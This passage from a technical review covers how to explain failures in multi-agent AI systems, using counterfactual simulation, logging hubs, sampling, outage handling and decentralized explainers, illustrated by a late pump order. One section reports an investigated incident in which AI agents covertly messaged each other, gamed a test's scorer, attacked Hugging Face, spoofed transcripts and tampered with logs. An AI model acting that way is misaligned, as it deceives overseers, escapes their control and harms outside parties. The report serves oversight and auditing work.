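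They then examined single agents carrying out tasks in many steps, so the results are not direct evidence about coordination. GPT-5 read the traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks and 33 web tasks without being told how they ended, and marked six kinds of fault. One fault, inconsistent state tracking, resembles the pump's old count, because the agent's information no longer matches the facts. In the airline tasks, GPT-5 marked this fault in 53 per cent of failed runs and 19 per cent of successful ones. Runs with the fault succeeded 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with 73.5 per cent for runs without it. These percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes, although the paper elsewhere counts 22 and 28. On either count, a few runs could change the result noticeably.

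To apply feature attribution to the same runs, the researchers reduced each airline trace to six yes-or-no answers, one for each kind of fault. They trained a small model to predict success from these answers, then ranked the faults by their influence on its predictions. Departures from the user's intent ranked first, followed by errors in state tracking. A developer could use the ranking to decide what to improve, but not to find where a particular booking went wrong. Someone who reads the full trace can at least name a specific step, because the trace still contains the individual steps.

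That person may still name the wrong step. Chaduvula and colleagues had no independent labels for the true causes, and they describe their conclusions as mainly correlational. GPT-5 marked incorrect tool use in 45 per cent of the successful airline runs but only 32 per cent of the failed ones, so an error visible in the log may not be what caused a run to fail. They suggest that many of these errors were minor and that the agents recovered from them.

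### What would have happened otherwise

Even a complete log records only what happened, while saying that a step caused a failure partly means saying what would have happened without it. For example, the pump trace shows an order placed without a deadline, so it can't show what would have followed if the order had included one. Simple arithmetic can work out the effect of an earlier order date, but how the supplier's agent would have responded to a deadline depends on how that agent makes decisions.

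If the agents are still available, an investigator can rerun part of the task. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version, keeps the earlier steps and reruns the later ones. It tries several corrections and holds the step responsible if any of them leads to success. This could blame an agent for a reasonable choice. If overnight delivery replaced standard shipping, the pump would arrive on time, so the supplier's agent would be held responsible, even though standard shipping was reasonable for an order with no deadline. *ReplayRCA* (2026), which uses replays to score other systems' diagnoses, acknowledges that a change that prevents a failure need not be at its earliest cause.

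Chance also complicates replays, because an agent built on a language model can act differently when it receives the same input twice. A second run may therefore succeed without any correction. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) addresses this by having the agent repeat the step under the same policy and measuring how the spread of outcomes changes. So far, the method has passed tests on artificial cases whose causes the researchers already knew.

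A simulator can replace agents that can't be rerun. *MACIE* (2025) replaces all of one agent's actions with baseline behaviour, uses a learned causal model to predict how the other agents and their surroundings would react, and averages the outcome over repeated trials. This estimates the agent's contribution as a whole, and its accuracy depends on how well the model has learned those reactions.

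Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, let a language model choose which alternatives to simulate. Their system, AXIS, starts with a user's question and a written description of what happened. The language model can then make four kinds of request to the simulator:

- *add* puts a new agent into the scene.
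- *remove* takes an agent out from the start.
- *whatif* makes an agent do something else from a given moment.
- *what* looks up an agent's state and action at a given moment.

The simulator returns the result, and the language model revises its explanation and chooses its next question. The model can stop once it judges that it has enough information, and must stop after ten rounds. It then combines its findings into one answer in response to a final prompt.

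In one driving scenario, a car cuts in front of another and slows down to turn right, and the second car moves to the left lane. The user asks why the second car changed lanes. AXIS reruns the simulation without the first car, and the second car stays in its lane. AXIS then puts the first car back and makes the second car stay in its lane, which makes the drive less safe and less efficient. Both results support the explanation that the second car changed lanes to avoid the first. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 gave a plausible but wrong reason, that the first car had moved ahead and created space.

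The researchers tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios, each with up to five vehicles. Another language model, Claude 3.5, judged each explanation by comparing it with one the researchers had written. AXIS raised the average correctness score for every model, by between 0.23 and 0.64 points on a five-point scale. The judge also used the explanations to predict a car's destination and next action. With AXIS, its destination predictions were more accurate for four of the five models, but its next-action predictions improved for two and got worse for three.

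These gains probably overstate AXIS's performance somewhat. For each question, the researchers reported the explanation from the round with the highest combined score for correctness and preference, but a real user would have no such score to choose by. No people took part in the evaluation, and Gyevnár and colleagues found that the judge sometimes marked an explanation down for leaving out exact times and distances, which a person might not want.

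AXIS did poorly when a driver behaved irrationally or a building hid a vehicle. The language models mostly treated every driver as sensible, so they never ran a simulation in which a driver behaved irrationally. An investigator of the late pump could make a similar mistake by testing different shipping options but never a different count.

It also needs a model of how every relevant agent behaves, which a hub does not get from storing logs. The researchers ran the driving tests in a simulator with a known road layout and standard planning methods for the vehicles. Purchasing agents that run on changing language models would be harder to reproduce.

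### A week of messages from 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were meant to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the records. Two came from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, and the third, Ryan Greenblatt, came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to the opening of their report, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

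The investigators had transcripts of the agents' work as well as the messages and files the agents had shared. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. Three people reading eight hours a day for six days would each have had to read about eight messages a minute to finish. They cannot have studied every message closely, so their conclusions depend partly on how they chose what to read.

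The investigators still determined from the records that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the test's automatic scorer to accept the cheating. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. No single agent's transcript could have shown the extent of this cooperation, which is a strong argument for letting an auditor see all the records together.

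The conclusion about motive is less secure than the count of agents because it relies partly on the agents' self-reports. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs. Even an investigator with access to the whole store therefore had to ask which records were genuine.

OpenAI also influenced what the investigation covered by defining the period that counted as part of the incident, and it could redact the published report. The investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers outside the company have to rely on that statement because they cannot search the records themselves.

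The records cannot show whether the agents would have attacked Hugging Face if they had been unable to talk to one another. The messages show that they cooperated, but a few agents working alone might have had the same idea. To find out, someone would have to rerun the test many times with the agents properly separated, and this time with no way to reach a real company.

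## What goes wrong at a single hub, and what helps?

The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had a week of records to search. An operator who relies on one hub may have fewer records after an incident, because the hub can discard them when it is overloaded and receives none while it is broken.

### More records than the hub can process

Suppose a hub serves 1,000 agents, and each agent sends two 20 kB records every second. The hub receives 2,000 records, or 40 MB, a second, which is about 3.5 TB a day. An ordinary hard disk can write 40 MB a second, but the hub also has to index the records so that people can search them. According to *How Brainstore works* (Goyal, 2026), writes to an earlier version of the store at Braintrust, which sells a tracing service, sometimes took minutes because one of its databases could not update its indexes as fast as records arrived.

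A simple formula from queueing theory shows how delay grows as a hub gets busier. Let *λ* be the average number of records that arrive each second and *μ* the average number that the hub can process each second. If records arrive at random, processing times also vary at random, and the hub handles one record at a time, the average time a record spends at the hub is

*T* = 1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

If the hub can process 2,500 records a second, adding agents has this effect:

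| Agents | Records per second | Share of capacity | Average delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 80% | 2 ms |
| 1,125 | 2,250 | 90% | 4 ms |
| 1,240 | 2,480 | 99.2% | 50 ms |
| 1,249 | 2,498 | 99.92% | 500 ms |
| 1,250 | 2,500 | 100% | grows without limit |

The first 125 extra agents add 2 ms to the delay, while going from 1,240 to 1,249 agents adds 450 ms. Even a half-second delay would not matter to an auditor who arrives weeks later. The serious damage starts when the load exceeds the hub's capacity. With 1,500 agents, the queue grows by 500 records a second, so 10 GB of memory for waiting records would fill in about 17 minutes. After that, the hub would have to discard records or make the agents wait. Real agents also send records in bursts, so a hub that can handle the average load may still overflow at busy times.

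In *The Benefit of Hindsight*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built a test system of 93 services, modelled on traces from Alibaba, and marked 1 per cent of requests as unusual. Every service sent all its records to a central collector, which was supposed to keep the traces of the marked requests. The collector kept nearly all of those traces complete at 1,000 requests a second, but only 71 per cent at 2,000 and 28 per cent at 3,000. When the researchers made the services wait for the collector instead of discarding records, it captured more complete traces, but the system's maximum request rate fell by 42 per cent.

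The usual remedy is to divide the work among several machines. In Braintrust's newer store, machines can write records with almost no coordination and build the indexes afterwards. Goyal says production systems send up to about 100,000 spans a second, 50 times the rate in the example. He is describing his own company's product, but if the figure is roughly right, the number of incoming records need not limit a hub whose operator can pay for enough machines. Dividing the records also affects searches. Braintrust keeps each customer's data in a separate partition, so if the hospital, the supplier and the carrier were separate customers, an auditor investigating the late pump would have to search three partitions of the same hub.

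### Storing a trace and reading it

If the hub in the example kept its records for seven years, as Microsoft's training unit suggests for financial firms, it would accumulate about 8,800 TB. Much of that might be repeated data. *The Hidden Footprint* (Yu, Gui and colleagues, 2026) measured the data that agents leave on disk. In a supply-chain quoting system already in use, the median task left 715 KB, but one task in ten left at least 81 MB.

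They also compared eight frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build agents. Some frameworks save the whole conversation again at every step. In one test, an agent read the same 2 KB status file 200 times and left 323 MB of records. In the framework with the fastest growth, doubling the number of steps nearly quadrupled the storage. Yu and colleagues then stored each distinct piece once and replaced every repeat with a pointer to it. This cut the records to between about a fifth and a thirty-third of their original size, and the researchers could still reconstruct the conversations as well as before. A hub that receives copies of such records could save space in the same way, but damage to one stored piece would then affect every record that points to it.

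More storage does not help the person or program that has to read the records. Goyal puts a typical agent trace at 10 MB. As plain text, that is roughly 1.7 million words, which would take someone reading 250 words a minute more than 110 hours. The reader also cannot skim it like an ordinary program's trace. Engineers usually know the shape of an ordinary trace before they open it (tianpan.co, *The Agent Trace That's Too Big to Debug*, 2026), but an agent decides during the task how many steps to take.

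An automatic explainer is also limited in how much it can read. If each trace is 10 MB, the hub in the example would receive about four a second. If an explainer took one minute per trace, the operator would need about 240 explainers running in parallel to keep up. Explaining traces only on request avoids most of that computation. But neither approach shortens the individual traces, and the methods that Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested for finding a decisive error did worst on the longest logs.

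Showing an outline first can help a reader. Gola (2026), in *We built SmithDB, the data layer for agent observability*, describes a database for the tracing service LangSmith that stores large fields separately and fetches them only when a user asks. An outline of the pump trace would show that the planning agent placed an order. The reader would have to open the order to find that it had no deadline, and nothing in the outline would suggest doing so.

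### Keeping only some of the traces

Many operators reduce load and storage by sampling, which means keeping some traces and discarding the rest. In head sampling, the system decides at the start of a task whether to keep its trace, before anyone knows how the task will end. In tail sampling, it decides after examining most or all of the trace.

Head sampling can fail badly if each agent decides independently which records to keep. Suppose three agents each keep a random 10 per cent of their records, and an auditor needs one record from each. The chance that all three records survive is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes the standard solution of basing the decision on the trace ID. Every agent that works on a task then makes the same choice, so the hub keeps all three records one time in ten.

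This solution would not help with the late pump, because the records needed to explain it belong to three separate tasks: the order, the stocktake of 24 February and the removal of three pumps on 27 February. If each task has its own trace ID, the chance of keeping all three is again one in 1,000. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling for systems that produce little data or that must keep everything by law. A hospital that places a few hundred orders a day could keep all its records.

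Tail sampling can keep every trace that contains an error or took unusually long. This saves storage but doesn't reduce the incoming load, because the agents still send everything to the collector. The collector also has to hold each trace until it can decide whether to keep it. OpenTelemetry's default wait is 30 seconds, according to an earlier version of *The Benefit of Hindsight* (2022). Gola reports that the record of an agent's operation ending can arrive minutes or even hours after the record of its start. The pump order took 11 days, and holding 11 days of records from the 1,000 agents in the example would take about 38 TB.

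The operator also has to choose the right rule. The pump order had no errors, so a rule that kept only traces with errors would discard it. A rule that kept orders delivered after the date of need would keep it, but by the time of delivery the collector would probably have discarded the stocktake, which had looked normal on 24 February.

### Collecting records after something goes wrong

In retroactive collection, machines record everything but send it to the hub only if a problem appears. Zhang, Xie and colleagues built a system called Hindsight that works as follows:

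1. Each machine writes its records of every request into a fixed amount of its own memory. When the memory fills up, the machine overwrites the oldest traces.
2. As a request passes between machines, each machine notes the address of the one before it.
3. When a program detects a symptom, such as an error or an unusually slow response, it triggers collection by reporting the trace ID to a central coordinator.
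4. The coordinator follows the addresses from machine to machine, and each machine sends its part of the trace to the central store.

In the 93-service test, Hindsight collected 99 to 100 per cent of the marked traces at every load and reduced the system's maximum throughput by less than 3.5 per cent. It sent at most 2.6 MB a second, compared with up to 78 MB for tail sampling. In a smaller test, with two services that did no other work, throughput fell by 0.9 per cent with Hindsight and by 41.7 per cent with tail sampling. In the 93-service test, the researchers triggered collection directly for the marked requests, so those results measure how well Hindsight gathers records, not how well it recognises a problem.

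Hindsight also handles overload better than systems whose machines discard records independently. In a test that limited how much the machines could send, a faulty trigger fired for half of all requests. Hindsight could not collect traces for all of them, but it still collected nearly all the traces from two rarer triggers. Its machines use the trace ID to choose what to discard, so they tend to discard the same traces instead of each leaving different ones incomplete.

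The main drawback is that a trigger has to fire before the machines overwrite the records. With 100 MB of memory per machine, Hindsight recovered over 90 per cent of traces in full when the trigger fired up to three seconds late, but fewer than 20 per cent when it fired 6.4 seconds late. The researchers estimate that the default of 1 GB gives the trigger about a minute. Agents produce records more slowly than the services in these tests, so the same memory could hold their records for longer. At 40 kB a second, one agent in the example would fill 1 GB in about seven hours. Keeping everything from the stocktake on 24 February to the delivery on 14 March would take about 62 GB per agent, which is more than many machines can hold in memory but cheap to store on disk.

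Retroactive collection also depends on someone or something noticing the problem. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) gives the example of an out-of-date memory record at step 3 that causes a failure at step 18. In the pump case, the supplier's and carrier's agents would detect nothing wrong at any step, so the hospital's system would have to trigger collection when 12 March passed without a pump arriving. If nobody noticed an agent's wrong result, the records would still be deleted on schedule.

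A trigger can also request related traces. In one Hindsight test, the researchers inserted ten expensive requests that held up a queue. The delays triggered collection of traces from the requests that had recently been through the queue, including all ten expensive ones. The hospital's trigger could likewise use the link from the order's trace to request the stocktake's trace.

Hindsight is a mixed design that keeps records local until a trigger and then collects them centrally. It still depends on the coordinator, because if the coordinator were down for longer than the machines keep their records, a trigger would come too late. Records survive an application crash because a separate program manages the memory that holds them, but they are lost if the machine itself fails.

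### When the hub is down

An outage at the hub stops the agents' work if they need its permission or instructions. Otherwise, it only leaves their actions unrecorded. A hospital would probably prefer a pump that keeps running without explanation to one that stops, while a bank might prefer to stop payments it cannot record.

Langfuse stores traces from applications built on language models, and it can also store the prompts that tell those applications what to do. *Incident Report for Nov 18, 2025* (Max, 2025) reports that Langfuse was unavailable for just over three hours when Cloudflare, a company that routes and protects web traffic, failed globally. Langfuse had three separate regions, but requests to all of them went through Cloudflare. Most of the traces that customers sent during the outage never arrived, and Langfuse could not recover them. Applications that were already running kept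 working with saved copies of their prompts, but those that started or restarted during the outage could not fetch their prompts and went down.

Agents can protect their records by saving them locally until the hub confirms receipt. In the 1,000-agent example, an outage as long as Langfuse's would require about 450 MB of space per agent. If the hub could then process 2,500 records a second while 2,000 new ones arrived each second, clearing the backlog would take about 12 and a half hours. LangChain's *Run ingest and run query degradation* (2025) reported that LangSmith was still working through a backlog of automatic evaluations after it recovered from an outage in June 2025. Agents may send a record twice if the confirmation goes missing, so the hub needs record IDs to remove duplicates.

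Saved copies of prompts let agents keep working through an outage, but the copies can become out of date. If the hospital had changed its instructions to require a deadline on every order, an agent still using the old copy would have continued to leave the deadline out.

The operator also has to notice when records stop arriving. On 1 May 2025, an expired security certificate caused about 55 per cent of requests to LangSmith's American service to fail for 28 minutes, including requests to submit records. Users noticed before the company did, according to LangChain's *LangSmith Incident on May 1, 2025* (2025). The company has since added an alarm for large drops in the number of incoming records. Without such an alarm, an operator could think agents are idle when their records are failing to arrive.

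### Why two copies can fail together

Availability is the share of time that a service works. A hub with 99.9 per cent availability is down for about 8.8 hours a year. The Langfuse outage alone would use up more than a third of that time.

Suppose the operator runs two replicas, or complete copies, either of which can do the whole job. If they fail independently, the chance that both are down at a given moment is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Availability rises to 99.9999 per cent, which allows about 32 seconds of downtime a year.

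The calculation changes a great deal if the replicas share even a few causes of failure. Suppose one-tenth of each replica's downtime comes from faults that stop both at once. These faults then stop the hub for 0.01 per cent of the year, or about 53 minutes, which is around 100 times the estimate for independent failures. Separate faults that happen to overlap add almost nothing. Two replicas are still much better than one, but removing the shared causes of failure would now help more than making each replica more reliable.

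Shared software is a common source of such faults. Datadog, which collects logs and measurements from its customers' systems, ran its service in five regions on three cloud providers. The regions had no direct connections, and Bernaille (2023), in *2023-03-08 incident*, writes that Datadog introduced its own changes one region at a time. The regions still failed together, and Lê-Quôc (2023), in *2023-03-08 Incident*, traces the outage to an automatic security update that the operating system installed between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC. On tens of thousands of machines across all five regions, the update deleted network routes that programs needed to communicate. Datadog took almost 27 hours to restore every service. It later recovered the data it had saved but not yet processed, although its *Backfilling historical data for March 8, 2023 incident* (2023) warned customers of possible gaps from the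 first few hours.

Datadog estimates that the update disconnected 50 to 60 per cent of its production machines, yet customers lost nearly all use of the service. This was partly because some of its databases needed a quorum, a minimum number of machines that must agree before the database will operate. A database with five machines and a quorum of three works normally after losing two machines but stops completely after losing a third. If each machine had held a separate fifth of the data, losing three would have left two-fifths available. Lê-Quôc found that databases that split their data this way coped better with the outage, but says quorums are much easier to manage day to day. An auditor would also need a clear warning that a search had covered only two-fifths of the records, since the missing ones might include the cause.

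An operator can reduce shared faults by running different software on each replica, or at least by updating the replicas at different times. Different software costs more to build and maintain, and two versions of a hub might interpret the same record differently. Staggering updates costs less, but one replica then gets security fixes later. Datadog turned off the automatic updates, which duplicated a process it already controlled.

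Replication protects against a failed disk, a crashed machine or a fire at one site, if the other copy is elsewhere and up to date. It also lets more people search the records at once. It doubles the storage but doesn't increase the number of records a hub can take in, because each full copy has to process them all. It doesn't improve the records either. Both copies would contain the same count of three spare pumps, and if someone deleted a record by mistake, the system would normally delete it from both. Recovering it would require an older backup that ordinary deletions don't affect.

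### Sensitive data in one place

A hub can contain sensitive data from every agent that reports to it. Agent records often include whole prompts and the results of tool calls, and Goyal notes that prompts often contain personal information. A hub for the late pump might hold the hospital's reason for needing it, the supplier's prices and the carrier's routes. Someone who broke into the hub could take all of this at once. A replica would give an intruder a second place to attack.

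An intruder could also change the records. If someone added a deadline to the stored copy of the pump order, the explainer would wrongly report that the supplier's agent had ignored it. Tamper-evident records can reveal such changes, but they do not stop an intruder from reading the data.

One precaution is to store less. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tracing layer that can record a short preview of a prompt and its hash. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and any change to the text almost certainly produces a different code. If the hub kept only the hash, the hospital could keep the full prompt and show it to an auditor, who would recalculate the hash to confirm that the text hadn't changed. This fails if the hospital deletes the prompt, because nobody can rebuild it from the hash. A hash also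 gives little protection to text with few possible values. An intruder could find a delivery date by calculating the hash of every date in the year and looking for a match.

Operators can also restrict who may open each company's records, delete the records sooner, or run the hub on their own machines. Goyal says that many customers need to run their own hub because prompts contain personal data. Each precaution makes the hub less convenient for an auditor. If the hospital, the supplier and the carrier each ran their own hub, no intruder could take everything from one place, but the auditor would again have three stores to search.

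### Messages that never reach the hub

Some interactions leave no record even at a hub that works perfectly, because an agent may have no code for reporting its actions or its framework may save nothing. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SmolAgents answered every question correctly but saved no data to disk in its documented configuration, so its accuracy did not reveal the missing records. The amount of data saved is also a poor guide to whether a record is complete. CrewAI and the OpenAI Agents SDK each saved about a third of a megabyte per task, but only the OpenAI Agents SDK saved enough to reconstruct exactly what the model had received at each step.

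Agents may also communicate through a channel that the operator has not connected to the hub. Two agents could exchange information through a shared file, and people could agree by telephone to change an order. OpenAI's agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages before they attacked Hugging Face. The hub's traces might look complete in all of these cases, and adding replicas would only copy the same incomplete account.

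An operator can close some of these routes by blocking direct connections between agents and sending their messages through a gateway, a program that records each message before passing it on. The gateway works even for agents that have no reporting code. But if it fails, it can stop the agents' work, as Cloudflare's failure stopped requests to Langfuse. The operator could let messages bypass a broken gateway, but those messages would go unrecorded. The hospital's gateway would also not record anything that happened entirely inside the supplier's systems.

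Testing can reveal gaps in a hub's records before an investigation depends on them. The tracing layer in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* marks faults that testers deliberately introduce into messages, tool calls and language model calls. An operator could run a known task, introduce a fault and check that the hub received every step. This test covers only the routes the tester knows about. To look for others, the operator could compare the hub's records with other evidence, such as invoices, delivery receipts or network traffic logs. An invoice for a pump with no matching order at the hub would show that the hub had not recorded part of the transaction.

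Even a record that reaches the hub can omit an important detail. *Towards an Agent Operating System* points out that OpenTelemetry spans do not capture how fresh an agent's memory is, and proposes tracing each output to the memories behind it and including their age. For the hospital, that would mean storing the date of the stocktake next to the count.

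## How can agents explain a joint outcome without a hub?

A designer can leave the records with the agents instead of collecting them in one place. The hospital manager still asks once why the pump was late, but the question passes from one agent's explainer to another until they trace the delay to a cause. The most detailed designs of this kind come from work on smart homes and robots. In a smart home, a heating controller, a window sensor and a set of blinds may come from different makers, and each has data that the others lack.

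### Passing a question from one component to the next

The smart-home system in *A Decentralized Explanatory System for Intelligent Cyber-Physical Systems* gives each device a local explanatory component, a small program that explains only that device. The composer, Spotlight, queries these components and combines their replies into one answer, without any expertise of its own in heating or blinds. Houzé, Diaconescu and Dessalles (2021), in *Using Decentralized Conflict-Abduction-Negation in Policy-Making*, describe a version of the procedure that accident investigators could also use.

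Every enquiry starts from a conflict between the facts and what someone expected or wanted. Let *P* be a statement that is either true or false, such as "the living room is cold". Its necessity, *ν(P)*, is a positive number if someone expects or wants *P* to be true, a negative number if they expect or want it to be false, and zero if they have no opinion. A conflict exists when *P* is true and *ν(P)* is negative, or when *P* is false and *ν(P)* is positive. The conflict is written (*P*, *N*), where *N* = *ν(P)*, and the size of *N* gives its intensity. The search then runs as follows:

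1. The coordinator looks up which component is responsible for *P* and sends it the conflict.
2. The component checks its own data. It can name a possible cause, consider what would follow if *P* were false, or give up.
3. If the component names a possible cause *C*, the coordinator looks up who is responsible for *C* and sends the conflict (*C*, *N*) there.
4. If the component gives up, or if no component is responsible for *P*, the coordinator goes back to an earlier conflict and looks for a different cause.
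5. The search ends when the coordinator has solved or discarded every conflict.

Suppose someone asks why the living room is cold. The coordinator sends the question to the temperature controller, which detects that the heating is on and returns an open window as a possible cause. The coordinator then sends that possible cause to the window's component as the next question, so the temperature controller needs no information about why windows open. In the smart-home version, components run simulations in step 2, because a device can't simply treat its sensor's measurement as false.

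In their examples, Houzé and colleagues reduce the intensity a little at each step, because a suggested cause is less certain than an observed effect. This also stops the search from following very long chains.

### The late pump, question by question

Suppose the hospital runs a coordinator, and each agent has a local component, as does the storeroom's computer system. The manager did not want a late pump, so the enquiry starts with (pump_late, −50).

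| Step | Component asked | Conflict sent | Reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Planning agent | (pump_late, −50) | Possible cause: slow delivery |
| 2 | Carrier's agent | (slow_delivery, −45) | Possible cause: standard shipping |
| 3 | Supplier's agent | (standard_shipping, −40) | Possible cause: no deadline on the order |
| 4 | Planning agent | (no_deadline, −35) | Gives up |
| 5 | Planning agent | (pump_late, −50), again | Possible cause: late order |
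| 6 | Planning agent | (late_order, −45) | Possible cause: three spare pumps reported |
| 7 | Stock agent | (three_spare_reported, −40) | Possible cause: pumps left after the stocktake |
| 8 | Storeroom system | (pumps_left, −35) | Confirmed: three left on 27 February |

Eight short questions uncover both faults without any company handing over a log. The coordinator can also save the calls as a tree, with one branch for the missing deadline and another for the old count, so an auditor can see which lines of enquiry it tried. At step 6, the planning agent's component supplies a connection missing from the hub's trace, because it can access the information the agent used when it put off the order.

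The enquiry could easily have gone wrong at step 7, where the stock agent's component has to allow for an error in its own count. If it replied that the stocktake had found three pumps and then gave up, the coordinator would never question the storeroom. Step 4 has a similar weakness, because "gives up" could mean that nothing caused the omission or that the component has no record of the cause, and the coordinator treats both the same way.

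A company may also prefer not to answer. In Houzé and colleagues' example of a crime linked to false news, a social media company gives up when the conflict reaches it with an intensity of 45, because investigating would be costly and would disclose personal information. The investigator starts again at 80, the conflict reaches the company at 75, and the company replies. If the supplier answered only questions with an intensity of at least 50, the hospital would get no answer at step 3 unless it started from 60 or more. But the procedure does not stop an investigator from starting every enquiry at a very high intensity, so the companies would also need a rule about who may do so.

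### How a component finds a possible cause

A component with a model of its device can work backwards from an effect to its causes. Many components have no such model, and some events are too rare for them to learn the causes from past cases. *What Should I Notice?* (Houzé, Dessalles and colleagues, 2022) proposes that the component should then suspect the most memorable past event. In the paper's example, a person switches on a new television for the first time and sees the lights dim and the blinds close. She suspects the television at once, although she has never seen this happen before.

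They measure memorability by how briefly a program can describe an event. A program can pick out "last year's hottest day" from its memory with a few filters, while an ordinary day needs an exact date. Let *K*<sub>d</sub>(*e*) be the smallest number of bits needed to pick out event *e*, and let *K*<sub>exp</sub>(*e*) be the average for similar events. The memorability of *e* is

*M*(*e*) = |*K*<sub>exp</sub>(*e*) − *K*<sub>d</sub>(*e*)|.

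The component is searching for the cause of a particular effect, so using facts about that effect adds no bits to a description. If the question is about pumps, for example, "pump" adds no bits. Suppose a typical storeroom event takes 20 bits to describe, but "the last time all the spare pumps left" takes 8. That event's score is the difference, 12, which would put it near the top of the list of possible causes.

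A memorable event may have had nothing to do with the outcome, so an investigator can use the score only to decide where to look first. An investigator who relies on it can also miss causes that weren't memorable. The stocktake of 24 February was routine and would score low, and the missing deadline has no score because it was not an event.

*CIRCE* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2024) looks for a single cause of the fact a user asks about, without first modelling the whole system. It approximates the cause with LIME, a common feature-attribution method. In simulated smart homes, the method gave relevant answers to a range of questions and scaled well with the number of variables. Finding one cause keeps the answer short, but in the pump case an enquiry could stop at the missing deadline and leave the old count undiscovered.

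### What the smart-home prototypes showed

After Spotlight's first proof of concept, Houze, Diaconescu and colleagues built a physical model of a house and fitted it with sensors (*A generic and modular reference architecture for self-explainable smart homes*, 2022). They tested scenarios in which devices record different things in different forms, people add and remove devices while the system is running, and a word such as "cold" means something different in January than in July. Each local component translates its device's readings into shared terms before communicating with the others.

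The prototype handled the scenarios, which is good evidence that the parts can work together but doesn't show how often the explanations are right. One household owns every device in the model, and the examples about accidents and crimes are fictional. Such limited evidence is typical of the field. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies of systems that explain themselves and found that most approaches were still concepts, with no agreed standard for evaluating them.

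### One interface and many explainers

Winikoff, whose architecture also has a single interface, calls each component's recorder a "black box", after the flight recorders in aircraft. A component that follows rules and one that classifies images need different black boxes, because different information explains their behaviour. He suggests several ways for the interface to find the right explainer:

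- It can send the question to every explainer and let those that cannot help reply "don't ask me".
- It can use a fixed index, if each kind of action belongs to only one component.
- It can look up a tag that the system attached to the action when a component carried it out.

An answer may also refer to another component. In Winikoff's example, an investigator asks why a self-driving car hit a pedestrian. The car replies that another vehicle was close behind and that the car could not carry out a different manoeuvre. The investigator then asks about the second reason. Further questions lead to the image processor, which had failed to recognise the pedestrian as human because packages partly hid the person. Here the investigator chooses which part of the answer to pursue, whereas in Spotlight the coordinator turns each suggested cause into the next question.

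An explainer can rely on its black box alone, or it can also interact with the component itself. For example, it could show the image processor slightly different pictures to see which ones the processor recognises as a pedestrian. Similarly, the supplier's explainer could give its own agent the pump order with a deadline added, and send back only the result.

Winikoff leaves open what to do when no single component is responsible. Suppose the self-driving car's sensing component detects an obstacle but decides against stopping because of the car behind. It passes the problem to the rules component, which decides against changing lanes and passes it to the planner. The planner decides that slowing down and hitting the obstacle is the least bad option left.

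A tag for the last decision would send the investigator to the planner, although the other two components had already ruled out the alternatives. Likewise, in the case of the late pump, the supplier's agent made the last decision that affected the delivery date, so a tag would send the manager to the one company that had acted reasonably on the order it received.

"Why not" questions are harder still. If the manager asks why nobody chose express shipping, there is no action to tag. The interface has to work out which component could have chosen it, and the answer depends on a record of rejected options, as it does with a hub.

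### An experiment with specialist explainers

In *HEXAR*, Love, Gebellí and colleagues (2026) built a similar system on a home-assistance robot and measured its accuracy. The robot had five components: a planner, a navigation system, a speech system, a procedure for asking people for help and a program that recommended pizzas. Each had its own explainer, and the explainers used different methods. For instance, the explainer for the help procedure used a causal model, while the one for speech filled in a template.

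A selector chose one explainer for each question. If the robot's latest plan was invalid or any of its actions had failed, the selector chose the explainer for the component involved. Otherwise, a language model picked an explainer from the wording of the question. The researchers set up 20 situations, ran each with three versions of the user's instruction, and asked three differently worded questions about every run. This gave 180 answers for each of three methods.

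| Method | Found the cause | Included something false | Found the cause with nothing false | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One chosen specialist | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |
| All five specialists, merged | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| One model with all the information | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |

Answers that merged all five accounts nearly always included the right cause but often added a wrong one. In one case the robot could not move because it was charging, and the chosen specialist gave only that reason. The merged answer wrongly added that the plan was faulty because it left out a trip to the kitchen for the coffee. A composer that asks every agent may therefore do worse than one that asks only the right agent.

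The single model scored low despite having the same information as the specialists, but the specialists also had knowledge that the researchers had built into them. The single model struggled most with questions about asking people for help, which covered 8 of the 20 situations and for which the specialist had a purpose-built causal model. It was competitive on navigation and planning, where the specialists were also language models. A hub could run the same five specialists on its central store, so the experiment supports dividing the explaining among specialists whether or not the operator keeps the records in one place.

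The three people who judged the answers were co-authors, although they did not know which method had produced each answer and rarely disagreed. A more serious limit is that the researchers assigned each situation to one component. The selector chose correctly in 179 of 180 cases, but the late pump would be harder to assign because no action failed, so the selector would have to rely on the wording of the question. "Why was the delivery late?" would probably lead it to the carrier's explainer, which would correctly reply that the carrier had delivered on schedule.

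### Explanations that move up a hierarchy

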